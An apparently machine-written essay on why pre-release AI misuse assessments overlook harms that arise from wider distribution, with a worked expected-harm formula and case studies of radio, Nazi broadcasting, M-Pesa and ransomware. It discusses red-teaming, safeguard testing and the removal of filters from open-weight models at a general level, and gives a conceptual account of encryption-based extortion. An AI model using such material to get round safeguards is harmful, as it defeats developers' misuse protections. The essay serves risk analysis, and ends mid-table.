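# Why misuse assessments before release miss uses that come from new ways of distributing AI

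## What is tested before an AI system is released, and what distribution means

In a pre-deployment misuse assessment, an AI developer judges how people could use a system to cause harm and whether to release it. Misuse means harm that a person causes with the system, not harm from the system's own errors or from aims its makers never intended. Since 2023, several leading developers have published their procedures for these assessments. The procedures focus on capability, meaning what a competent person can get a system to do.

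An AI capability has no effect until people can use it, and distribution is how it reaches them. The question is whether assessments that focus on capability miss the harmful and beneficial uses that appear when an existing capability reaches new people. For example, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that app makers put simple interfaces on top of image generators, and that people, including minors, used the apps to make sexual images of others without their consent. The underlying models could already make such images before these interfaces existed.

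### The steps of an assessment

A developer usually starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might do harm, to whom, by which steps, and at which of those steps the system would help. The tests that follow depend on this account, since a test that imitates a lone amateur reveals little about what a state laboratory could do. These accounts often lack detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI company Magic described someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing attackers, which include skill, money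 and time but not the number of attackers.

Capability tests come next, to find out whether the system can do the dangerous task at all. Many are automated. Zhang describes LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and a virology test of 322 questions about practical problems in the laboratory. Developers can easily rerun such tests and use them to compare models. But the tests poorly imitate the back and forth of a real project, in which a person tries something, fails and returns with a new question.

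In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary and try to get harmful results, which shows the developer some of what a determined user could extract that a fixed list of questions would not reveal. The results depend a good deal on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

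Neither method shows whether the system makes a difference to the person using it. Researchers test this with uplift trials, which measure how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the system than without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading language models and another group ordinary internet search, then set both the same biosecurity questions. The group with the language models was about four times as accurate. This figure is useful because the comparison with internet search isolates marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. But the trial measured uplift per person, and because the researchers recruited the novices, it cannot show how many people would have tried unprompted.

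The developer then tests how hard it is to get past the safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case. A red team tries to get a list of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long that takes. The developer uses this time, along with estimates of how long a novice would persist, to work out a level of risk and compare it with a threshold.

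To simplify that model, Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, whether or not the developer releases the assistant. An assistant's score would therefore be the same even if its release led thousands of new people to try. The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

The last step before release is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached its "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI was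 rewriting those rules by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that developers' frameworks generally set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and none for the risk itself.

Developers consider distribution before release. They can release a system to a small group first or keep it on their own servers, and Bengio and colleagues note that such choices can substantially change exposure to risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal use and external release, with those for external release aimed at misuse "at scale". So developers mostly treat limits on distribution as a remedy for worrying results in capability tests, and they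 have less reason to consider distribution when a system passes those tests.

### What distribution consists of

Distribution covers how many people can use a model, what access costs them, how much skill they need, which interface they use, what other systems the model connects to, and who supervises its use.

People long debated the release of AI systems in terms of a single scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides that scale into six levels. API access, which lets other software use a model that stays on the developer's servers, is near the middle. Open weights, which the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, are towards the open end.

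Two years later, Solaiman and colleagues argued that the scale leaves out too much. They distinguished release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which is whether a given person can do anything with it. They divided access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill and tools) and utility (such as whether the system works in the user's language or handles images).

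Their own figures from early 2025 show how much this changes. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines required at least eight specialised Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight and beside Llama on the closed-to-open scale, ran on a personal computer. People without the hardware for the big Llama model could rent it through another company's API for $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, so the same weights reached two very different groups of people.

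How closely a developer can supervise a model does not necessarily depend on how many people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests and block accounts, and it may do this for a very large public that needs no technical skill to use the model. A developer can't monitor weights running on a private computer, but the cost and know-how required may keep most people from running them, so an "open" model is not necessarily widely distributed.

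Connections fit less neatly into the three axes. A model inside a social network has an audience. An agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps of a task on its own, can also act on what it writes. Solaiman and colleagues do make the related point that distribution limits the impact of AI-generated disinformation.

Solaiman and colleagues' utility axis overlaps with capability. A model that learns to write good Amharic can do something new and also becomes useful to millions more people, and no definitions would cleanly separate the two changes. They also list benefits and risks for each variable but don't weight the variables, so the list is a good checklist for a release decision but doesn't show whether a lower price matters more than a better filter.

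### A formula for expected harm

A piece of simple accounting helps with that. For one kind of misuse over one year:

**expected harm = people with access × share who try × attempts each × chance an attempt succeeds × chance it is not stopped × harm per success**

"Succeeds" here means that the attempt would work if nothing intervened. The next term covers anything that might intervene, such as the developer's filters, a bank or the police.

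Capability tests, red-teaming and uplift trials give evidence about the chance of success and, to some extent, harm per success, since a more able system may bring bigger targets within reach. Safeguard tests give evidence about the chance that nobody stops the attempt. None of these tests measures the first three terms, which depend mainly on distribution. Distribution also affects the later terms, because a good interface raises an unskilled person's chance of success and supervision affects the chance of being stopped. A change in distribution can also shift several terms at once. Opening a system to the public brings in less able people, which lowers the average chance of success. It also adds users who look for ways around the safeguards and share what they find, which is why Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release.

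The formula closely resembles one that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, and asked how AI would change each. With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor drove the rise in all seven. Nine human experts worked through one ransomware scenario. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one. A language model took the experts' place in the other scenarios, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

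Every scenario gives the attackers unrestricted access to the AI, and the estimated number of attackers varies with the model's score on capability benchmarks. Because distribution is the same in every scenario, this result doesn't show that distribution and capability matter about equally. The experts' disagreement is still relevant to distribution, because they are least sure of the quantities, including the number of attackers, which wider access would change.

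The table below uses invented numbers. System A is more capable than system B but has far fewer users. The first two columns cover the same ordinary fraud, and the third covers a severe attack that only A can help with.

| Invented figures | A, fraud | B, fraud | A, severe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10,000 | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Share who try | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
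| Attempts each | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Chance an attempt succeeds | 40% | 4% | 5% |
| Chance it is not stopped | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20 billion |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$100,000** | **$50 million** | **$200 million** |

For fraud, A is ten times as likely to succeed, but B does 500 times the harm because it has 5,000 times as many users. A capability test would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. For the severe attack, A has the higher expected harm. One person tries it using A, with a 1% chance of success, and the expected harm is four times that of all B's frauds together. B's 50 million users add nothing to the expected harm from this attack because B's chance of success at it is zero. If A's developer gave it as many users as B, with the other figures unchanged, the expected harm from the severe attack would be $1 trillion.

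What gets assessed also depends on severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, concerns catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. System B would stay below that threshold with any number of users, because each of its frauds costs $10,000. There are sound reasons to put catastrophic cases first, as the third column suggests, but a single-incident threshold excludes harms made up of many small incidents. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery.

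### The claim and its rivals

Because the terms are multiplied together, whether distribution matters more than capability depends on their values. A narrower claim can be tested against history: when a use surprised the people who had assessed a technology, the ability usually already existed, and the change was in who could access it, at what price, or by what means. A case counts against this claim if the harm required an ability that no earlier system had, or if testers foresaw the use before release and prevented the harm.

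A rival explanation is that capability, rather than distribution, drives the worst harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) supports this view, reporting that evaluations of leading models commonly find high-risk capabilities, especially in cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. If no earlier model could do that, Astra raised the chance of success above zero, which wider distribution of older models could not have done. But a model that needs no guidance also needs less skill from its user, so a gain in capability can look to the user exactly like wider distribution. To tell the two apart, an assessor can ask whether a competent person could already have done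 the same thing with the older system.

The other rival explanation is that the safeguards failed rather than the assessments. If a developer foresaw a use but built a poor filter against it, the assessment missed nothing, and wide distribution only increased the resulting harm. This explanation is strong where the developer runs the model on its own servers and could have blocked the request. It is weaker for open weights, because the developer chose a form of release in which it can't stop people from removing the filter.

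## Radio, from private messages to broadcasting

Radio is an early example of a technology whose makers and buyers judged it for one use, but whose largest effects came from another. In 1899 the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated his wireless telegraph, which sent Morse code, to Americans at the America's Cup yacht races off New York. According to *Inventing American Broadcasting, 1899-1922* (Douglas, 1987), Marconi concentrated on steamship companies and newspapers, which already needed such a device, and offered them a way to send messages from one known sender to one known receiver. He had no plans to transmit voices or address the public.

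### Why an open signal counted as a defect

Wireless was poorly suited to private messages. Its signals spread in all directions, so anyone in range with a receiver could pick them up, and other stations could drown them out. In 1907 a *New York Times* reporter listened through the headphones of Walter Willenborg, a young hobbyist in Hoboken, New Jersey, as Marconi's stations in Nova Scotia and Ireland exchanged messages. Only the messages in cipher stayed private. When the reporter asked to see what the equipment could do to other people's messages, Willenborg jammed an operator at Atlantic Highlands until the man gave up and let him go first.

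So the misuses a buyer of wireless had reason to worry about were eavesdropping and interference, and both were real problems. Michael Pupin, a professor at Columbia University, expected voice transmission to make them worse. He told the *Times* that thousands of voices in the air would produce a babel and leave nobody any privacy.

Broadcasting also faced a commercial objection. The Electrician's *Hertzian Telegraphy at the Physical Society*, from January 1898, reports a London lecture in which the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested that people sometimes wanted to "shout to the world", for instance to send political speeches to the press. The journal's writer replied that nobody would pay for this, because nothing could stop non-subscribers from listening free. The objection was fair, as Americans were still arguing about how to pay for programmes in 1922, when the telephone company AT&T began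 selling advertising on its station WEAF.

### How amateurs and De Forest found an audience

Amateur operators, most of them boys and young men, had little need for secrecy. Douglas points out that the openness that put off institutional customers gave amateurs more stations to hear and more people to talk to. Amateurs also had cheap equipment. In 1906 two inventors found that crystals of carborundum and silicon could detect radio waves, which made it possible to build a sturdy, simple receiver. A vacuum tube, a more advanced device similar to a light bulb, could both detect and amplify weak signals, but an early one cost five dollars, about half a week's pay.

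The Radio Act of 1912 confined amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, the part of the spectrum that commercial and military users wanted least. The government had less than $38,000 in 1913 to inspect stations and license operators across the country, and many amateurs ignored the law. The government also published a directory of licensed amateurs, which showed them how many others there were to reach. The number of licensed amateurs rose from 322 in 1913 to 13,581 in 1917, and there were an estimated 150,000 unlicensed receiving stations.

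Lee De Forest, the inventor of the improved vacuum tube, had wanted to broadcast to the public since the winter of 1906–07. He loved opera but could often afford only standing room. He told the *Times* that he looked forward to opera in every home, followed by news and even advertising. His early attempts went badly. When he broadcast a performance from the Metropolitan Opera in January 1910, the reporters he had invited heard mostly Morse code from another operator.

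By 1916 the equipment was much better. Telephony's *Wireless Transmission of News* (1916) describes De Forest's nightly programmes from his laboratory at Highbridge, New York. His staff put a microphone inside a gramophone cabinet, and a vacuum-tube transmitter sent the music, with war bulletins between records, to several thousand amateurs within range. De Forest estimated that the country had at least 200,000 amateur sets, and he thought a few powerful stations could supply the whole country with news, as a kind of spoken newspaper. On election night in 1916 he broadcast six hours of coverage and ended by wrongly announcing that Charles Evans Hughes had won the presidency.

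The large companies paid little attention to broadcasting. When AT&T negotiated for the rights to De Forest's tube, it barred him from two-party calls but let him keep the distribution of news and music, which it regarded as a hobby. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government closed all amateur stations, and it did not let amateurs transmit again until September 1919.

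Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, was among those who returned to the air. He could get transmitting tubes that shops did not yet sell. He played records from his own station near Pittsburgh, and listeners wrote in to request songs. In September 1920 a local department store advertised ten-dollar receivers for hearing Conrad's concerts. Harry Davis, a vice-president of Westinghouse, saw the advertisement and concluded that the industry had been wrong to develop voice radio as a confidential service when its real field was "wide publicity". Westinghouse built Conrad a stronger station, KDKA, which broadcast the presidential election results on 2 November 1920. Americans spent $60 million on radio sets and parts in 1922 and $358 million in 1924.

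### The "Radio Music Box" memo

One document suggests that someone in the radio message business had foreseen broadcasting years earlier. David Sarnoff, a manager at Marconi's American company and later president of its successor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), proposed a "Radio Music Box" for the parlour table. It would receive music, lectures and baseball scores from a transmitter with a range of 25 to 50 miles. Sarnoff suggested a price of about $75 and calculated that selling to one million families, 7% of the total, would bring in $75 million.

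The memo's date is important but disputed. Sarnoff sometimes dated it September 1915, while the usual date is November 1916. The text comes from a history of radio that Gleason Archer published in 1938 with RCA's help, and Archer never saw the original. The historian Louise Benjamin later found a short note in Sarnoff's papers, dated 8 November 1916, that mentions a "music box scheme". She found nothing from 1915 or 1916 nearly as detailed as the famous version, which appears almost word for word in a report Sarnoff wrote in January 1920.

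At most, this evidence shows that Sarnoff had the idea by late 1916, when De Forest was already broadcasting every night in the same city, and a full plan by January 1920, ten months before KDKA's election broadcast. That is still impressive foresight, but it was about a product. Sarnoff expected broadcasting to be funded by receiver sales, which turned out not to be enough, and every use he listed was harmless. In an internal memo, engineers at AT&T (1921) similarly pictured a president's speech travelling by wire to radio stations and to halls with loudspeakers in every large town. They discussed the quality of the lines and the risk of interruption, but not what else a government might do with such a system.

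### What needed new technology

Marconi's early transmitters used sparks to produce short bursts of radio waves. These could carry Morse code but not speech or music, which needed a continuous wave that could be varied to match the sound. Broadcasting opera was therefore technically impossible in 1899, even if people had wanted to do it. Inventors tried high-speed generators and electric arcs before vacuum tubes made continuous waves practical.

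Sending one message to many receivers required no new technology, because every spark transmitter already did it, even when its owner meant to reach only one. Lodge's idea of sending speeches to newspapers could have worked with Morse code, since a newspaper could employ a trained operator.

Voice transmission did not lead to broadcasting by itself either. In 1915 engineers used De Forest's type of tube to send a voice from Arlington, near Washington, to Honolulu, as a test of long-distance telephone calls. A year later De Forest was using such tubes to transmit dance music to anyone who wanted to listen. From 1919 RCA's managers had better access to the technology than almost anyone, but they still planned to make their money from messages across the oceans.

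A competent engineer therefore could not have broadcast speech with the equipment of 1899 but could have done so with that of 1916. Broadcasting was held back at first by a lack of capability, and between 1916 and 1920 mostly by a lack of distribution, though the wartime ban caused some of the delay and RCA did not sell transmitting tubes until 1921. Voice transmission was a new technical capability, and it also greatly increased the number of people who could use a receiver, because the amateurs' parents and friends no longer needed to learn Morse.

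### The same transmitters under two governments

The best measurements of how broadcasting affected politics come from Germany, where control of a national radio network changed hands within a few weeks. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) covers the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933 in more than 900 districts.

German radio had three political phases in those years. Until 1929 it carried concerts, lectures and weather, and a 1926 regulation banned political content. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Germany's democratic Weimar government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches slanted in its favour. It kept the Nazis and the Communists off the radio, apart from three Nazi appearances in the summer of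 1932. The third phase began when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the March election he spoke on the radio 16 times, and Nazi officials as a whole appeared 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

To estimate radio's effect on votes, Adena and colleagues calculated the radio signal's strength in each district from the transmitters' location, power and frequency and the terrain in between. They then estimated the share of households that would subscribe to radio at that strength. If radio affected votes, the Nazi vote should have grown more slowly in districts with good reception when the broadcasts were hostile to the party, and faster when they were friendly.

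Districts with good reception may have differed from others in ways that also affected the Nazi vote. German broadcasters put transmitters where they would reach the most people, so reception was best in and around big cities. The abstract of an earlier version of *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* calls the variation in reception "quasi-random", which overstates how random it was. To account for these differences, the researchers compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion, unemployment and how people had voted in 1924, before most Germans had access to radio. They also tested for effects in elections where radio should have had none. Signal strength had no significant relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when the programmes were still apolitical. Of 120 such checks on elections before 1929, four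 gave a result at the 5% significance level, which is about what chance would produce.

In a further check, the researchers fixed each district's signal at its strength in a single year and ran the analysis for both 1930 and 1933. Whichever year they chose, good reception went with smaller Nazi gains in 1930 and larger ones in 1933. An unmeasured difference between districts could explain one of these results, but to explain both, its effect would have to reverse at the same time as the broadcasts' political slant.

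In September 1930, each percentage point of households that the model predicted would subscribe to radio lowered the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76%, so radio reduced the Nazi vote by about 0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 points. Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%, close behind the largest party, the Social Democrats, at 24.5%. In March 1933, each point of predicted subscription raised the Nazi vote by 0.128 points. The average predicted rate was 22.83%, so radio added about 2.9 points. Without it, the Nazis would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%.

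The second figure is harder to interpret than the first. It comes from the growth in the Nazi vote since November 1932, when the broadcasts still opposed the party, so the 2.9 points probably combine the effect of Nazi speeches with the effect of ending hostile broadcasts. They amount to about a quarter of the Nazis' gain between the two elections. Most of the rest had other causes, and during the campaign the government arrested Communist leaders and suspended civil liberties.

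Radio was less effective for the Nazis in that campaign than it had been for their opponents. Assuming four listeners per subscription, the researchers estimate that the message against extremist parties in 1930 changed the behaviour of 36.8% of the people it reached who could still be persuaded, while the call to vote Nazi in 1933 changed that of 9.8%. The later campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since those who are put off can stay at home.

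### Why the effect depended on the listeners

After 1933, elections no longer measured opinion, so the researchers turned to acts of hostility towards Jews. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations before 1942, many of which began when ordinary Germans denounced their neighbours. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities), there were on average 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. Signal strength had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials had largely organised.

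The effect of radio varied sharply with how antisemitic a city had been before it arrived. Adena and colleagues measured this earlier antisemitism using records of the Black Death, when mobs in many German towns killed Jews. In cities with a pogrom in 1349, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no pogrom, stronger reception was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

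The proposed explanation is that people judge a broadcaster by what they already believe. Listeners who shared the prejudice took the broadcasts as confirmation. Others recognised the claims as false, thought worse of the regime for making them, and may have become more willing to resist it or to hide Jews. Because hostility fell in tolerant cities, at least some of the propaganda's effect must have come from changing people's minds, in one direction or the other. Merely telling people that they could attack Jews without punishment might have had no effect in those cities, but it should not have reduced hostility there.

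The backfiring result depends mainly on an odd proxy for attitudes in the 1930s, a massacre six centuries earlier. The more general pattern has better support, because Nazi radio also had larger effects where more people had voted for a far-right list in 1924 and where land ownership was more unequal.

Historians disagree about how much radio contributed to the Nazis' rise. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power or used it as they did without radio. The historian Heidi Tworek argues in *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* that people misread this boast, and that radio helped the Nazis keep power more than win it. The election figures mostly support her view. Over the three years before Hitler became chancellor, radio on balance reduced his party's vote.

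### How far the analogy holds

Between November 1932 and March 1933, the transmitters and receivers hardly changed. An engineer testing the network's capabilities would have got the same results before and after Hitler took office. But control over what went on the air changed, and with it radio went from lowering the Nazi vote to raising it. This strongly supports the idea that control of a channel can matter more than its technical abilities, at least over a short period when those abilities stay fixed.

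Wider distribution of radio receivers raised expected harm by increasing the harm that each person who misused the network could do. The number of people who could misuse it did not grow, because only a handful could ever broadcast. An AI feature that posts to a mass audience, such as the Grok image editor built into X, increases both the number of people who can misuse it and the harm each can do.

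The radio analogy is weaker as evidence that misuse is hard to foresee. Nobody made a formal misuse assessment of radio, so its history cannot show that such an assessment would have missed anything. Lodge and De Forest also foresaw broadcasting itself, and American magazine writers in 1922 wondered whether a leader with a microphone might tell millions of people what to think. In 1924 the German interior minister, Karl Jarres, warned that uncontrolled radio could be used for abusive political influence over the masses.

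In response to Jarres's warning, the state took a majority stake in the company that produced radio news and made its editors follow the official line. In 1932 it also placed the regional broadcasters under the interior ministry. These measures guarded against extremists outside the government but not against extremists who came to run it. *Agencies of disruption*, a review of Tworek's book on German news agencies, likewise notes that Weimar officials had built wider controls on news to preserve democracy, and that the Nazis found them ready for use.

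Germany still had reason to control radio. Keeping the Nazis off the air seems to have reduced their vote share by about four percentage points in 1930, and an open network would have let Hitler broadcast years earlier. The officials chose a safeguard that worked against a real threat, but they had not considered who might later take over that safeguard.

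## Mobile money and ransomware, two uses of new payment channels

German radio let a handful of people speak to millions, but anyone who joins a payment network can both send and receive. A new payment channel therefore gives many more people the chance to do good or harm. The Kenyan mobile money service M-Pesa and the digital currency Bitcoin let people without a bank account pay each other over long distances. Kenyans used M-Pesa to support relatives in the countryside, and criminals used Bitcoin to collect ransoms from people whose files they had locked. Both uses relied on tools that had existed for years, text messages for M-Pesa and encryption for ransomware.

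### A pilot for repaying loans

M-Pesa began as a way to repay small loans. Two of its creators, Nick Hughes and Susie Lonie, tell the story in *M-PESA* (2007). Hughes was an executive at the British phone company Vodafone, and Lonie ran the project in Kenya with Safaricom, the country's largest mobile operator. Hughes won nearly £1 million from a British government fund for widening access to financial services, and Vodafone matched it. He described the project as "a new application of existing technology" because it would run on ordinary text messages.

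Their partner was Faulu Kenya, a lender whose customers mostly ran small businesses. Borrowers met every week in groups of about 20 and gave their repayments to a treasurer, who carried the cash to a bank with other members as bodyguards. M-Pesa was meant to replace that trip. A customer would hand cash to an agent, usually a shop that already sold phone credit, and receive the same amount as electronic money. The customer could send it to someone else through a phone menu, and the recipient could collect cash from another agent. A bank held real money equal to all the electronic money in the system.

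The pilot started on 11 October 2005 with eight agent shops and nearly 500 borrowers, who each got a free phone. The team saw transaction patterns that loan repayments could not explain, so they sent researchers to find out what people were doing. Businesses were paying each other. Some of the larger ones kept their takings in M-Pesa overnight, because the banks closed before the agents did. Travellers deposited cash at one end of a journey and withdrew it at the other. One woman sent her husband bus fare home after thieves robbed him.

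Faulu, the lender, benefited less. Its clerks printed out the electronic records and retyped them, and borrowers stopped coming to the weekly meetings, which Faulu valued. The team decided that a national launch with a lender would be too complicated. Practically every Kenyan Lonie worked with sent money to family up country, often in disguised parcels on buses that robbers might stop. So when Safaricom launched M-Pesa nationally in March 2007, it dropped loan repayment and marketed the service as a way to "Send Money Home". More than 20,000 customers registered in the first month, well ahead of the plan.

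The pilot's menu had offered transfers between individuals from the start, but the team had treated this function as secondary. They learned how much people wanted it because the borrowers were using real money and were free to ignore the intended purpose. A technical test of loan repayments would have shown only whether the repayments worked.

### Why M-Pesa spread in Kenya

By 2010 M-Pesa had 11.9 million customers, or 54% of Kenyan adults, according to *Mobile Payments Go Viral* (2010). Similar services grew much more slowly elsewhere. *Designing Mobile Money Services* (Mas and Morawczynski, 2009) reports that South Africa's WIZZIT had attracted 250,000 customers in more than four years. A Tanzanian version of M-Pesa launched in April 2008 and had only just passed 100,000 customers a year later.

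*Designing Mobile Money Services* points to several reasons for the gap between Kenya and Tanzania, which the software cannot explain. Many Kenyans had moved to cities and supported families at home, registration was easy, and Safaricom had a trusted brand and 77% of the market for phone calls. Agents were also essential, because electronic money is of little use to someone who cannot turn it into cash. Kenya eventually had about 110,000 agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines. In South Africa, where far more people already had bank accounts, two large operators later closed their mobile money services.

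### Did it reduce poverty?

The best-known estimate comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). Suri and Jack studied access to M-Pesa rather than use of it, because people who sign up may already be richer or have richer relatives. They measured access as the number of agents within one kilometre of a household. They then examined how growth in that number between 2008 and 2010 related to the household's circumstances in 2014, comparing households within the same small administrative area.

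The method works only if the first agents did not choose places where people were already about to prosper. Suri and Jack found no link between households' earlier consumption and the number of agents that later opened nearby. They left out agents who arrived after 2010, when companies may have been placing them more strategically.

Each additional agent reduced the share of households in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 per person per day, by 0.7 percentage points. The effect was about twice as large for households headed by women. For them, going from no agents nearby to six reduced extreme poverty by 9.2 points, compared with a rate of 43.3% across the whole sample. Suri and Jack multiplied the effect per agent by the average growth in agents and scaled the result up to the whole country. They estimated that this growth had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenyan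 households, out of extreme poverty. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main work.

When Suri and Jack measured the change in consumption since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, only households headed by women had gained from having more agents. The survey shrank from 3,000 households to 1,608 because the researchers dropped Nairobi and lost track of 35% of the households elsewhere. The poverty results held up in villages where fewer households had dropped out. The economist Dean Karlan, quoted by MIT News, called the findings "provocative and enticing".

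Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject Suri and Jack's findings almost entirely. They object that there was no control group and that agents may have set up near wealthier customers. The first objection is too strong, since households with little growth in agents served as the comparison. Suri and Jack's checks make the second less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody assigned the agents at random.

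Bateman and his co-authors also point out that almost 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year, and that new traders take customers from existing ones. The estimate should already reflect business failures, because the 2014 survey covered households near agents whether or not the households' businesses had survived. Lost customers are a bigger problem. If a woman near an agent opens a stall and takes sales from a trader who lives farther away, her household gains and the comparison household gets poorer, so the estimate overstates the benefit. Applying that estimate to the whole country would exaggerate the number of households helped.

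Bateman and colleagues' point about debt is the most relevant to misuse. M-Pesa customers later got access to M-Shwari, an instant phone-loan service that had more than 15 million accounts in a country of 50 million. Bateman and colleagues describe young people borrowing this way and sending the money straight to betting sites. Borrowing can also raise a household's consumption for a while, so researchers could mistake some debt for progress in survey data. The evidence that M-Pesa helped poor households headed by women is fairly good, but the estimate of 194,000 households lifted out of poverty is much less certain.

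### Extortion by encryption, described in advance

In 1989 Joseph Popp sent floppy disks to people who had attended a World Health Organization conference on AIDS. The disks held a program that gave information about the risk of infection. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program encrypted the hard drive and told victims to send a "licence fee" to a post office box in Panama. Police arrested Popp and prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of blackmail, but he never stood trial because of his mental health, according to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*.

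The program, known as the AIDS Trojan, had a technical flaw as well as a slow way of collecting money. It contained the key to its own encryption, so an expert could extract the key and recover the files. In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) described how an attacker could avoid this by using encryption in which only the attacker holds the key that unlocks the files. They built a working example, tested it under containment and proposed defences. They thought it better to investigate such attacks than to wait for criminals to carry them out.

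They even suggested that the attacker could demand electronic money, more than ten years before Bitcoin. In a 2017 Communications of the ACM article, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recalled how people had responded to the idea. Some said the attack did no more than deleting a hard drive would. Others insisted that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book on the subject thought it had "little practical use" for people who seriously studied malicious software.

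For a long time these critics seemed to have a point. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* describes 2007 to 2010 as the heyday of a cruder form of extortion, in which software blocked access to the computer without encrypting its files.

### Bitcoin and the affiliates

Open Forum argues that to become a business, ransomware also needed communications that were hard to monitor and a way to take payments outside financial regulation. The anonymity network Tor supplied the communications in 2004, and cryptocurrencies later supplied the payment method. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransom payments that US financial institutions reported for 2022 to 2024, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). An analyst at the blockchain company Chainalysis told Bashir (2026) that investigators can trace Bitcoin, but criminals still prefer it because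 it crosses borders instantly and is easy to use and sell.

Bitcoin alone did not immediately make ransomware a huge industry. In *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018) traced payments to 35 of the more than 500 known ransomware families and found at least $12.8 million between 2013 and mid-2017. Young and Yung cited an estimate of $1 billion a year in 2017, so the size of the early business is very uncertain.

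Criminals also divided the work between developers, who supplied the software, and affiliates, who spread it for a share of the profits. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) notes that even a novice could now launch an attack. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), which analyses 7,321 Bitcoin addresses that received ransoms, finds that these affiliate schemes grew rapidly after 2019 and came to earn more than traditional ransomware, both per payment and in total.

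Other criminals specialised in breaking into company networks and selling the access. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

The table combines Chainalysis's estimates of worldwide payments with the US reports collected by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. The Chainalysis figures for 2021 to 2023 come from its report on 2023, as reported in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*.

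| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Payments reported to FinCEN | Incidents reported to FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | – | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
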